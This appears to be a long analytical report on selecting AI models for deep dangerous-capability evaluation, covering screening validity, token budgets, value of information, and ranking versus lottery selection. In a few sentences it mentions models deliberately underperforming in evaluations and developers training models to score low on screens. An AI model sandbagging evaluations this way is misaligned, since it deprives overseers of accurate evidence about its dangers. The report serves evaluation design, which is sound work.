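| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Higher budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
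| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

A small budget can change how models rank if it lowers some scores more than others. McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest models stopped improving early on FrontierMath, while later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. A fixed budget can therefore bias screening against newer models, which are often the ones an evaluator most wants to catch. The evidence from FrontierMath alone is thin, since the researchers used only twelve of its problems.

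AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) adds evidence from cybersecurity. It reports tests run with the security company Irregular on models released up to November 2025. The models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million, and newer models gained more from larger budgets. AISI warns that a model with a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million, which could put it over a danger threshold. A run at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so the total cost depends mainly on the number of tasks and repetitions.

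AISI's later article *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, meaning the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. At the frontier, the estimated horizon for narrow cyber tasks was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made the upward trend in horizons among models released over the past year about 60 percent steeper. A screen with the smaller budget would have understated both what the best models could do and how fast models were improving.

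Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts them off first. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt with human working time on 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. Tasks that take a person a minute needed thousands of tokens, and tasks that take an hour needed millions. One simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

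Larger budgets did not help on HealthBench, and newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks. An evaluator can check a screen by testing a few old and new models at several budgets. If a model's score is still rising at the highest budget, that score is only a lower limit on what the model can do. If the models' ranking changes as the budget grows, the evaluator should not use rankings from smaller budgets.

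### Weak set-ups and unsuitable tasks

The software and instructions around a model can also hide its abilities. McFadyen and colleagues found that allowing further submissions after the first raised success rates by between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Sometimes the problem is the format of the answers. Wang and colleagues dropped Qwen3-32B from their R-Judge results because their software could not interpret 21 percent of its answers. If a dangerous-capability test counts such answers as failures, a capable model can appear harmless. Evaluators should read a sample of failed attempts and, where the set-up seems to be at fault, retry with better instructions or tools.

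Contamination, by contrast, can inflate a score. Many models may have seen benchmark questions during training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a high score can reflect memory rather than ability. In a screen for dangerous capabilities, this produces false positives, which can take a place in deep evaluation away from a more dangerous model. Evaluators can check for contamination with new, unpublished questions of similar difficulty. A model that does much worse on these has probably memorized some of the old ones. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that a model may also deliberately underperform in an evaluation.

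It is harder to tell whether the tasks resemble the real danger. One method is to check whether tests of supposedly the same thing rank models similarly, and whether tests of different things rank them differently. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Rankings from safety benchmarks with the same stated subject were often only weakly correlated. Some benchmarks agreed more because they had a similar format than because they covered the same subject. One score from BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other measures of bias.

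When two safety tests agree only weakly, an evaluator cannot substitute one for the other, though both may still be good tests, since "safety" covers many different behaviours. Wang and colleagues found that three safety benchmarks for AI agents ranked the same 18 models differently. The small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm but recognized only 4 percent of the safe records in R-Judge. AgentHarm rates a model as safer the less of a harmful task it completes, so a model may score as safe because it is too weak to finish the task, even if it does not refuse. Such a score can be acceptable when screening for what the model could do today, but it is poor evidence that the model will refuse once it becomes more capable.

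Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, warns that when social-science methods are used to extract underlying capabilities from benchmark scores, the results often reflect model size. A screen built this way might select the largest models for deep evaluation, whatever danger it was meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks and found recurring flaws in how they define their subject, choose tasks and score answers. Evaluators therefore need direct evidence that a screen predicts what deep evaluation finds, and cannot rely on the screen's name or reputation.

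### Why validity falls above the threshold

Errors of a given size matter more when models' scores are close together. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem in model development, where researchers compare small models to decide how to train a large one. They measured *signal* as the gap between the best and worst scores, and *noise* as the standard deviation of a model's scores near the end of its training, each divided by the average score. The ratio of signal to noise indicated fairly well whether the ranking of small models would hold at a larger size, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks. Neither measure did so alone.

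Applying a threshold to the score lowers this ratio among the models that pass. In the twelve-model example, the five candidates were all within 15 points of each other, but the noise was as large as before. The resulting fall in validity is called *range restriction*.

The size of the fall follows from a short calculation. Let X be the screening score and Y the true risk, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all models. Call the validity r. If X and Y are jointly normal, then

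Y = rX + √(1 − r²) Z,

where Z is the part of the risk unrelated to the score, also with a standard deviation of 1. Selecting models by X does not change Z. Suppose the scores of the models that pass have a standard deviation of u. Among these models, the covariance of X and Y is ru², and the variance of Y is r²u² + 1 − r². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the validity among them:

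r′ = ru / √(r²u² + 1 − r²).

If scores are normally distributed and the top 20 percent of models pass, u is about 0.47. A validity of 0.70 across all models then falls to 0.33/0.79, or about 0.42, among those that pass. The table shows other cases.

| Validity across all models | Top 50% pass | Top 20% pass | Top 10% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
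| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

With a validity of 0.70, the higher-scoring of two models drawn at random is more dangerous about 75 percent of the time. If both come from the top 20 percent, this falls to about 63 percent, which weakens the case for ranking over a lottery, though not decisively.

The exact figures assume joint normality. If a few models are far more dangerous than the rest and also have by far the highest scores, validity above the threshold may be higher than these figures. The formula also applies only when the evaluator uses the same score for the threshold and the ranking. A separate test that measures the danger more directly may rank the candidates better.

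### Estimating validity from few models

To estimate validity, an evaluator needs a group of models that have both a screening score and a deep evaluation. The group should include models with low, middling and high scores. The people doing the deep evaluations should not know the scores, because knowing them might influence how hard they look. The evaluator then calculates the correlation between the screening scores and the deep evaluation results, separately for each danger.

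A common approximation for the uncertainty uses Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent models. The evaluator adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, then converts the ends back into correlations. For an observed validity of 0.70, the 95 percent intervals are as follows.

| Models with deep evaluations | 95 percent interval |
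|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 to 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.37 to 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 |

A public institute may need more than a year to complete twenty deep evaluations, and may still be unable to tell whether the screen is mediocre or very good. Sharing results between institutes would help, provided they used comparable methods.

Even these intervals are too narrow if several models come from the same developer. Related models may share training data and methods, so three versions of one model provide less information than three unrelated models. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a test of how well models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, after adjusting for general knowledge. Treating their 19 models as independent would give an interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9. When they resampled whole developers rather than individual models, the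 interval was 0.17 to 0.97. Desai and colleagues also resampled whole model families.

Small groups of models can also show correlations where no real relationship exists. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between safety on AgentHarm and the ability to recognize safe records in R-Judge, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Leaving out one developer's models changed the 18-model correlation to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer. In another comparison with about the same number of models, they calculated that the true correlation would have to be about 0.62 for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

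Many evaluators will have deep results only for models that passed the screen. If they know how widely scores vary across all models, they can reverse the range-restriction formula:

r = r′ / √(r′² + u²(1 − r′²)).

With u = 0.47, an observed validity of 0.42 among the models that passed corresponds to about 0.70 across all models. But the correction also widens the confidence interval. If the 0.42 comes from 20 models, its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.73 before correction and from roughly −0.06 to 0.91 after. An evaluator with those results could not rule out either a worthless screen or an excellent one.

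## Working out what a deep evaluation of each model is worth

Once an evaluator knows a screen's validity, it can estimate how likely each candidate is to be dangerous. Testing the most worrying candidates first can waste evaluation slots, because a developer might restrict some of those models whatever the evaluation finds.

The *value of information* from a test is how much loss it is expected to avoid because its result may change a decision. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines this value assuming the result is put to its best possible use. The value is never negative under this definition, because a decision-maker can always ignore the result. For a deep evaluation, the decisions are whether to release the model, which safeguards to add and who gets access. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) therefore recommends starting any evaluation by identifying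 who will use the result and for what decision.

### The value of a perfect test

Suppose a model is dangerous with probability p. If it is dangerous and the developer releases it without safeguards, the harm is H. Safeguards cost C, which is less than H, and prevent all the harm. Without a test, the decision-maker compares the expected harm, pH, with C and chooses the smaller. A perfect test lets them pay C only when the model is dangerous, at an expected cost of pC. The test is therefore worth

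min(pH, C) − pC.

The table shows the results when H is 10 and C is 1.

| Probability of danger | Best choice without a test | Its expected cost | Expected cost with a perfect test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | No safeguards | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | Either | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | Safeguards | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | Safeguards | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The value of a deep evaluation is highest at p = C/H, where the decision-maker has no reason to prefer either choice. Testing a model with a 90 percent chance of being dangerous is worth only a ninth as much as testing one with a 10 percent chance.

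This can change which of the five candidates in the twelve-model example are tested. Suppose past evaluations suggest that A, B, C, D and E have probabilities of danger of 0.60, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.08. A perfect test would then be worth 0.40, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.72, respectively. If we rank the models by score, A and B get the two slots. If we rank them by the value of testing, D and C get the slots, and A and B get safeguards without a test.

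### What the developer would do without a test

That conclusion holds only if someone adds the safeguards. Developers sometimes add them before they know whether a model needs them. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It could remove them later if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

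A public evaluator often cannot count on this. Britain's institute is not a regulator, and developers decide whether to release their models, as the trade association techUK (2024) noted. Suppose a developer will add safeguards only if an evaluation finds danger. Without a test, the expected loss is pH however large p is, so a perfect test is worth pH − pC, or p(H − C). Testing A is now worth 5.40 and testing D only 1.35, so the model that looks most dangerous is the best one to test.

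An evaluator unsure how a developer will behave can average the two cases, weighted by their probabilities. If there is a 90 percent chance that the developers of A and D would add safeguards wherever p justifies them, and a 10 percent chance that they would wait for evidence, testing either model is worth 0.90. If the chance that they would act without evidence is below 90 percent, A is the better choice. An evaluator that cannot impose safeguards should therefore usually favour the models that look most dangerous, unless it has good reason to think their developers will add safeguards without waiting for evidence.

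### When the test makes mistakes

Real evaluations miss some dangers and raise some false alarms. Let s be the share of dangerous models that the test catches (its sensitivity) and t the share of harmless models that it clears (its specificity). If the decision-maker follows the result, the expected cost is

p[sC + (1 − s)H] + (1 − p)(1 − t)C.

The value of the test is min(pH, C) minus this cost, or zero if that is negative. With s = 0.8 and t = 0.9, the value falls from 0.45 to about 0.27 at p = 0.05 and from 0.90 to 0.63 at p = 0.10. It is zero at p = 0.50 and p = 0.90. A clean result would lower a probability of 50 percent only to about 18 percent, which is still above the 10 percent at which safeguards are worth their cost, so a cautious decision-maker would keep them whatever the result.

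Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to test a patient or start treatment at once. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give formulas for the range in which a test can change the decision. In the terms used here, the odds of danger, p/(1 − p), must lie between

(1 − t)C / [s(H − C)] and tC / [(1 − s)(H − C)].

In the example, that means a probability between about 1.4 and 33 percent.

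Decroo, Henríquez-Trujillo and colleagues (2017), in *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*, considered HIV-positive patients in Uganda who had signs of tuberculosis but a negative result under the microscope. Using a threshold calculated for Rwanda, they took treatment to be worthwhile above a 12 percent chance of disease. The Xpert test catches only about 61 percent of cases in such patients, so a negative result is weak evidence. They estimated that if the chance before testing was above 28 percent, treatment would be worthwhile even after a negative result, so doctors should treat without testing. The Ugandan patients had about a 17 percent chance of having the disease, so the test could still change whether they should be treated.

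Deep evaluations of AI models can be similarly inconclusive. Anthropic reported in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high either, and an extensive laboratory trial left the level of risk unclear.

An imperfect test keeps much more of its value when the developer will not act without evidence, because a positive result may be the only thing that leads to safeguards. For model A, the imperfect test is then worth about 4.3, compared with 5.4 for a perfect test.

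### A rule for acting without testing

In *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation*, Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2026) studied this choice for aid programmes that must decide whom to help. A computer model gives each person or place a risk score, which is the probability of needing help. Even a perfect score leaves *aleatoric uncertainty*, the chance variation among cases that look the same. If ten fields each have a 30 percent risk of containing landmines, about three contain them, but the scores don't identify which. The programme can pay to find out before it acts. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues call this "screening", but it corresponds to deep evaluation here because it reveals the true state of a case.

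They proved that the programme should help the highest-risk cases directly, investigate a band of cases just below them, and leave the rest. Suppose 100 models have probabilities of being dangerous spread evenly between 0 and 1, and there is money for 30 sets of safeguards and 10 deep evaluations. The best plan is to put safeguards on the roughly 23 models with a probability above 0.77 and test the ten between 0.67 and 0.77. About seven of those ten will turn out to be dangerous and get the remaining safeguards. Tests are less useful on the riskiest models, which usually need safeguards anyway, and on the safest, which seldom do.

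When one budget pays for both testing and acting, the boundary between them depends only on the two costs. The programme should act without testing above a risk of

1 − (cost of testing / cost of acting).

A deep evaluation saves the cost of safeguards only when the model is harmless, which has probability 1 − p. If the evaluation costs 0.2 and safeguards cost 1, testing is worthwhile only if 1 − p is more than 0.2, so the boundary is p = 0.8. If testing costs as much as safeguards, the programme should never test. If the programme cannot afford safeguards for every model above the boundary, it should spend nothing on testing.

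The method also worked with imperfect risk scores. In a simulation using demining records from Granada, a Colombian municipality, teams could clear a tenth of the land. Without investigation, fewer than 40 percent of the cells they cleared contained explosives. When they first investigated an equal number of well-chosen cells, that share rose to 70 percent. A simpler rule, investigating the cells just below the cutoff for clearance, did about 12 percentage points worse.

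Several of the assumptions fail for AI models:

- Cortes-Gomez and colleagues assume exact risk scores in their proofs. Their demining model learned from about 26,000 cells, while an evaluator may have twenty past deep evaluations.
- They assume that investigation never makes a mistake. As the example above shows, errors can remove all the value of testing well below the boundary.
- Each case either needs help or does not, and its state is fixed. A model's danger is a matter of degree and can change when someone adds tools or retrains it.
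- Every correct decision is worth the same, although a mistake about one AI model may do far more damage than a mistake about another.
- One organization pays for both testing and acting. A public institute pays for its evaluations, but the developer pays for the safeguards and may refuse to add them.

The rule is still useful to a developer that controls both budgets. Once the developer has built a good filter for dangerous biology questions, adding the filter to its next model may cost less than a long investigation into whether that model needs it. Anthropic made a similar choice about the risk of models sabotaging its work. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold that would require a report on this risk, but found it increasingly difficult to rule that out. It had already committed to writing such reports for all future frontier models clearly more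 capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

### Users, open weights and time

So far H and C have been the same for every model. In practice, they may differ more than the probabilities do.

Health economists multiply the value of information per person by the number of people the decision affects over its effective lifetime, as *Cost-effectiveness of direct surgery versus preoperative octreotide therapy* explains. *The cost-effectiveness of a theory-based online health behaviour intervention* estimated that perfect information about an online health programme for new students was worth £39 per person, or £18.3 million for the 464,891 people who started university in Britain in 2012. If an AI model gives bad medical advice, doubling its users may likewise double both H and C, and so double the value of testing it. Scaling by the number of users works less well for biological weapons, where a single user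 could cause most of the harm.

Mougan and colleagues also suggest using open-source availability as an early sign of risk. It matters especially because open release is irreversible. Suppose a model runs on its developer's own servers, and the developer would notice and stop any harm early enough to limit the total to 2.5, including the cost of belated safeguards. At p = 0.10 and C = 1, a perfect test before release is worth 0.15. If the developer instead published the parameters and the harm reached the full 10, the test would be worth 0.90.

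Safeguards may also cost more for an open model, since withholding the parameters may be the only reliable one. If that costs 4, the value of a perfect test peaks at 2.40, when p = 0.40. An evaluator should therefore look for a more dangerous-looking model when safeguards cost more.

A result must also arrive before the decision, as *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) stresses. The evaluator can multiply a test's value by the chance that someone will receive the result in time and act on it. A test valued at 0.90 with a 50 percent chance of being used in time has an expected value of 0.45, less than the 0.54 for a test valued at 0.60 with a 90 percent chance. Anthropic's laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

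Acting on results can be slower than producing them. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a firm that got new findings about its AI agents every two weeks but changed the system in use only three times in five months. The firm may have had too few engineers to make repairs or preferred to release changes in batches. Either way, more frequent testing would have done little good unless the firm also made changes more often.

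### Models that share a base

Testing one model can also provide information about related models. Suppose J and K are two versions of the same base model, each with a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and H and C are again 10 and 1. If J is dangerous, K has a 60 percent chance of being dangerous. If J is harmless, K's chance falls to about 4 percent.

A perfect test of J is worth 0.90 for J itself and another 0.50 for K, because K's developer can add safeguards if J proves dangerous and leave them off otherwise. Testing K after J adds only 0.40 to this total of 1.40, so the second slot should probably go to an unrelated model. The benefit for K depends on how the two versions differ. A clean result for J is weak evidence about K if K's developer has since trained K on virology papers or removed its safeguards.

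### Whether anyone can estimate H and p

A reader may object that nobody knows these numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how far capability tests can inform decisions about risk as an unsolved problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer gave minimal detail on how it determined the severity and probability of harms. It also recommended explicit estimates of both.

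Even in medicine, with much better data, estimates vary widely. De Rooij and colleagues found that calculations based on harms and benefits put the threshold for treating tuberculosis at around a 2 to 3 percent chance of the disease, while most doctors said they would not treat below 20 to 50 percent. In Rwanda, including cost and the doctors' regret at treating a healthy patient raised one calculated threshold from 2.8 to 11.9 percent. The ratio of H to C is 40 at a threshold of 2.5 percent, but only 2 at a threshold of 50 percent.

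An evaluator only needs to rank the candidates, and the ranking depends more on the ratio of H to C than on either amount. To estimate the ratio, the evaluator can ask experts how many harmless models they would restrict to stop one dangerous one. An answer of nine implies that the expert would restrict a model if it had at least a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, so H = 10C. Asking several experts separately gives a range of estimates. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* tests a related approach, in which people weigh the harms intuitively.

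Suppose C is 1 and four candidates share the same H, which could be anywhere from 5 to 20. If their developers will add safeguards wherever p justifies them, perfect tests have these values.

| Model | Range for p | Range for the value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.40 to 0.90 |
| M | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| N | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.004 to 0.095 |
| O | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.95 |

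L comes before M, and M before N, despite a fourfold uncertainty about H. O comes before N, but its place relative to L and M is unclear. If the developers will not act without evidence, however, M comes first whatever H is. The evaluator may therefore learn more by asking developers what they plan to do than by refining its estimate of H.

Rough ranges are less useful when the possible harm is catastrophic. If H is 1,000 times C, safeguards are worthwhile for any model with more than a 0.1 percent chance of being dangerous. The imperfect test above misses a fifth of dangerous models. A clean result from it could justify removing safeguards only if the model's chance of being dangerous was below about 0.45 percent before the test. Few evaluators could say with confidence whether a model's chance was that low.

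## Ranking or drawing lots: the expected results compared

An evaluator with only rough estimates of harm may decide to treat all dangerous models as equally harmful. Suppose also that a deep evaluation always finds danger where it exists, and that no developer will add safeguards without such an evaluation. The aim is then to find as many dangerous models as possible with the available slots. On average, ranking finds more than a lottery if the screen is even slightly informative, and the same number if it is uninformative. A lottery finds more only if high scores are a sign of safety and the evaluator doesn't know it.

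### Twenty candidates and five slots

Suppose there are 20 candidate models, 4 of them dangerous, and 5 deep-evaluation slots. A lottery gives each model a 25 percent chance of a slot, so on average it selects 4 × 0.25 = 1 dangerous model.

Suppose a screen scores each model "high" or "low", and gives a high score to 70 percent of dangerous models and 30 percent of safe ones. On average, 2.8 dangerous models and 4.8 safe ones score high. The chance that a high scorer is dangerous is 2.8/7.6, or 37 percent. If the evaluator gives all five slots to high scorers, it finds 5 × 2.8/7.6 = 1.84 dangerous models on average. The table compares this screen with three others.

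| Screen | Dangerous models scoring high | Safe models scoring high | Found by ranking | Found by lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 70% | 30% | 1.84 | 1.00 |
| Weak | 55% | 45% | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Uninformative | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Misleading | 30% | 50% | 0.65 | 1.00 |

If a share π of the candidates is dangerous, and the screen scores a share a of dangerous models and b of safe ones high, then n slots find

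nπa / [πa + (1 − π)b]

dangerous models, provided there are at least n high scorers. A lottery finds nπ. Ranking finds more whenever a is greater than b, however small the difference.

The calculation uses average group sizes. In practice, the number of high scorers varies by chance, and sometimes the evaluator has to fill a slot with a low scorer. Allowing for this raises the figure for the informative screen slightly, to 1.88. Ranking then finds none of the four dangerous models about 5 percent of the time, compared with about 28 percent for a lottery.

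The informative screen nearly doubles the number of dangerous models found, even though it is not especially good. It misses 30 percent of the dangerous models, most of its high scorers are safe, and its validity is only 0.33.

A screen could be misleading because a small token budget held down the scores of the newest and most capable models, or because a developer trained a dangerous model to do badly on the test. But if the evaluator knew the screen was misleading, it could test the low scorers first. That would find 5 × 2.8/10.8 = 1.30 dangerous models, again more than a lottery would.

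### The gain from ranking on a numerical score

Most screens give a numerical score, and danger is often a matter of degree. We can therefore compare the two methods by how much higher the average true risk of the models selected for deep evaluation is under ranking than under a lottery.

Suppose an evaluator has 12 candidates and 4 slots, and the scores are normally distributed. The four highest scores will average 1.02 standard deviations above the mean of all twelve. Only part of that lead reflects true risk, and if the relationship is linear, that part equals the validity. So

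gain in average true risk = validity × 1.02 standard deviations.

| Validity among the candidates | Gain from ranking, in standard deviations of true risk |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 |

The validity used here must be the validity among the candidates, which is lower than the validity across all models because of range restriction. A screen with a validity of 0.70 across all models has a validity of about 0.42 among the top fifth, so the second row is the realistic one for that screen. A gain of 0.43 standard deviations moves the average tested model from the middle of the candidates to about the 67th percentile. With a validity of 0.20, it reaches only the 58th.

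Scores above a threshold are not normally distributed, because most lie just above it, but this makes little difference. With an exponential distribution, which is similarly crowded at the bottom, the top four of twelve also average 1.02 standard deviations above the mean.

### Why noise alone does not justify a lottery

If the evaluator knows only the screening scores, and they are equally reliable, the highest-scoring model is at least as likely as any other to be the most dangerous. Because screening is noisy, it may still not be the most dangerous, and with many close candidates it probably isn't. Drawing lots would move evaluation slots from models with a higher chance of being dangerous to models with a lower one.

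Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prove a general version of this. They write about a funder choosing among grant proposals, but the proof doesn't depend on that setting. The funder sees review scores, which may be very inaccurate, and chooses a ranking of the proposals. The benefit depends on that ranking and on the proposals' true quality. They show in Proposition 2.1 that if the funder knows the joint probability distribution of scores and true quality, some deterministic rule maximizes the expected benefit.

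Once the scores are in, the funder can calculate the expected benefit of every possible ranking. There are finitely many rankings, so at least one is the best. A lottery over rankings has an expected benefit equal to the weighted average of theirs, so it cannot have a higher expected benefit than the best ranking. This is true for any set of scores the funder might have seen.

Suppose an evaluator will find 1.84 dangerous models on average by ranking and 0.48 by testing the low scorers first. Tossing a coin to choose between the two methods will find 1.16 on average, and no choice of odds can raise the average above 1.84. If several choices are tied for best, a lottery among them has the same expected result as picking the first alphabetically.

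The proposition does not say that the evaluator should rank by raw score. Suppose true risk has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 across all models. Model P scores 80 on a test with noise of 15 points, and model Q scores 74 on a test with noise of 3. If everything is normally distributed, the best estimate of a model's true risk is

50 + (score − 50) × 100 / (100 + noise²).

This gives about 59 for P and 72 for Q, so Q should be tested first despite its lower score. Evaluators should make this kind of correction before ranking models that were screened with different numbers of runs or different software.

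A simulation by Goldberg and colleagues shows how much such corrections can matter. They generated 50 sets of reviews resembling those of Swiss grant panels and 50 resembling those of a computer science conference. Some reviewers were stricter than others, and the funder had to select the top third. Ranking by the raw average score did much worse than ranking by scores that a statistical model had corrected for strictness. Two partial lotteries based on the same model did about as well as the corrected ranking. The simulation favours the corrected methods, because the same type of model both generated and corrected the reviews, whereas real reviewers err in more complicated ways.

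### Assumptions behind the arguments for chance

Decision theorists had long used the same reasoning against randomizing in general. In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2019) asks which assumptions of that reasoning fail when randomizing seems sensible. The table applies his approach to choosing which models get deep evaluation.

| Argument for chance | Assumption it drops |
|---|---|
| Unknown bias | The evaluator knows how scores are related to danger |
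| Worst-case protection | The aim is the best result on average |
| Learning | Only the present round of testing matters |
| Deterrence | Developers do not react to the selection rule |
| Limited memory | The evaluator can use all its past data |
| Fairness | Only the result matters, not how the evaluator reached it |
| Saved deliberation | Working out the best choice costs nothing |

### Unknown bias

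An evaluator may suspect that its screen is biased without knowing in which direction. Goldberg and colleagues argue that funders are in this position because statistical models of reviewers' errors have worked poorly in practice, funders seldom learn the true quality of what they reviewed, and future success may be inherently hard to predict. An evaluator with few past deep evaluations has much the same problem. If it ranks models by their screening results, it repeats any errors in the screen, which a lottery would avoid.

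A defender of ranking can reply that the evaluator can assign a probability to the screen being informative. Suppose the screen is either the informative one in the first table or the misleading one. Ranking finds 1.84 dangerous models on average in the first case and 0.65 in the second, so it beats the lottery's 1.00 if the chance that the screen is informative is above 29 percent. Testing the low scorers first finds 0.48 in the first case and 1.30 in the second, so it beats the lottery if that chance is below 36 percent. Whatever the probability, at least one of the two fixed rules does better than drawing lots.

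An evaluator unwilling to name any probability can still hedge without a lottery by testing two high scorers and three low scorers. On average, it then finds about 1.03 dangerous models if the screen is informative and 1.04 if it is misleading. Both are slightly better than a lottery's result, but this mix gives up most of the benefit of an informative screen.

There is little evidence on how often a plausible ranking of AI models turns out to be misleading. The closest evidence comes from Broadwater and Broadwater, who ranked prompts rather than models. They tried six methods, and the five that learned from earlier failures beat random choice on both models tested. The sixth, which ranked the longest prompts first, relied on a guess about what makes prompts risky and did worse than random choice on one model. A screen that nobody has checked against deep evaluations is more like the sixth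 method, because it also relies on a guess about what indicates risk.

An evaluator should therefore be more willing to rank if it has even imprecise evidence of positive validity. In the earlier example of 20 deep evaluations with an observed validity of 0.42, the 95 percent interval ran from −0.03 to 0.73. There is a great deal of doubt about how useful that screen is, but little doubt that its validity is positive.

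### Protection against the worst case

The strongest mathematical case for a lottery is its expected result in the worst case. Suppose the evaluator assumes nothing about which 4 of the 20 candidates are dangerous. Any fixed rule for selecting five models could miss all four, so it guarantees nothing. A lottery that selects five finds 1.00 dangerous models on average, whichever four are dangerous.

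Goldberg and colleagues develop this idea for cases of *Knightian uncertainty*, where the funder knows something but not enough to calculate probabilities. The funder gives each proposal an interval of possible quality, for example from the lowest to the highest score it received. A proposal is better than another if its interval lies entirely above the other's, but if the intervals overlap, either proposal could be better. The funder then chooses the selection with the best expected result under the least favourable ordering that the intervals allow, and that selection may need to be random.

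Researchers used reviews of 353 real Swiss grant proposals to test what happens when scores are missing and the funder allows for every value the missing scores could have taken. When 40 percent of the scores were missing, nearly all the intervals overlapped, and the worst-case result of ranking fell almost to zero.

The guarantee depends on the order of events. *On the Optimality of Randomization in Experimental Design* (2020) describes a game in which a researcher announces the odds of a lottery, and Nature then chooses the facts that are worst for the researcher without knowing how the draw will come out. If Nature had to announce its own odds first, the researcher would gain nothing from randomizing. *The Power of Noise* gives the example of quicksort, a method for sorting lists that can be very slow when a list is in certain orders. If the program makes some of its choices at random,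 no particular order reliably slows it down.

A defender of ranking can reasonably reply that which models are dangerous is already settled when the evaluator chooses, and no adversary is changing them in response. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible draws. After the draw, the evaluator has five particular models, and there is a 28 percent chance that none is dangerous. An evaluator that draws lots when it has the informative screen also finds on average 0.84 fewer dangerous models per round than it would by ranking, a loss of almost half. Goldberg and colleagues themselves accept that a decision-maker with a trustworthy probability model may do better by not choosing at random.

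Worst-case reasoning makes more sense when the evaluator has almost no evidence. For a new kind of danger, with no past deep evaluations and a screen designed for something else, a probability would be little more than a guess. Worst-case reasoning also makes more sense when someone really is arranging the facts to suit themselves, as a developer who wants to avoid testing might.

### Learning and deterrence

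If evaluators test only high scorers, they never find out how many dangerous models score low. A lottery would give them that information. If a lottery fills 5 slots from 20 candidates each year, a developer with one candidate a year has a 76 percent chance of at least one deep evaluation in five years, even if its models always score low. Under ranking, those models might never be tested.

Icard compares this type of problem to ordering in a restaurant. A customer who always orders a familiar dish will never discover a better one, so risking a worse meal now can be worth it for the sake of later ones. On the last visit, though, the customer has no reason to experiment. The standard reply is that a planner with suitable probabilities could work out exactly which unfamiliar dishes to try and when. An evaluator could likewise pick the low scorers from which it would learn most. Icard notes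 that solving such problems exactly is computationally impractical, so a random choice may be a reasonable substitute.

Deterrence is different because the selection rule affects which models developers build. A developer that knows the threshold and the test can tune a model to score just below the models that get slots, but this doesn't help it avoid selection by lottery. In Icard's terms, the facts now depend on the evaluator's choice. Similarly, an opponent in rock-paper-scissors who learns your strategy will adapt to it, and will gain less from doing so the more unpredictable your strategy is.

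A defender of ranking can give two answers, though both are weaker than the replies about noise. The first is that secrecy also makes a rule unpredictable, and the American government, for example, keeps its hacking benchmark classified. But developers may work out a secret rule after seeing which models get tested over several rounds. The second is that the evaluator can treat a developer's motive to hide something as evidence, and move a model up the ranking if its score looks suspiciously convenient. But developers may anticipate the evaluator better than the evaluator anticipates them.

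### Limited memory and fairness

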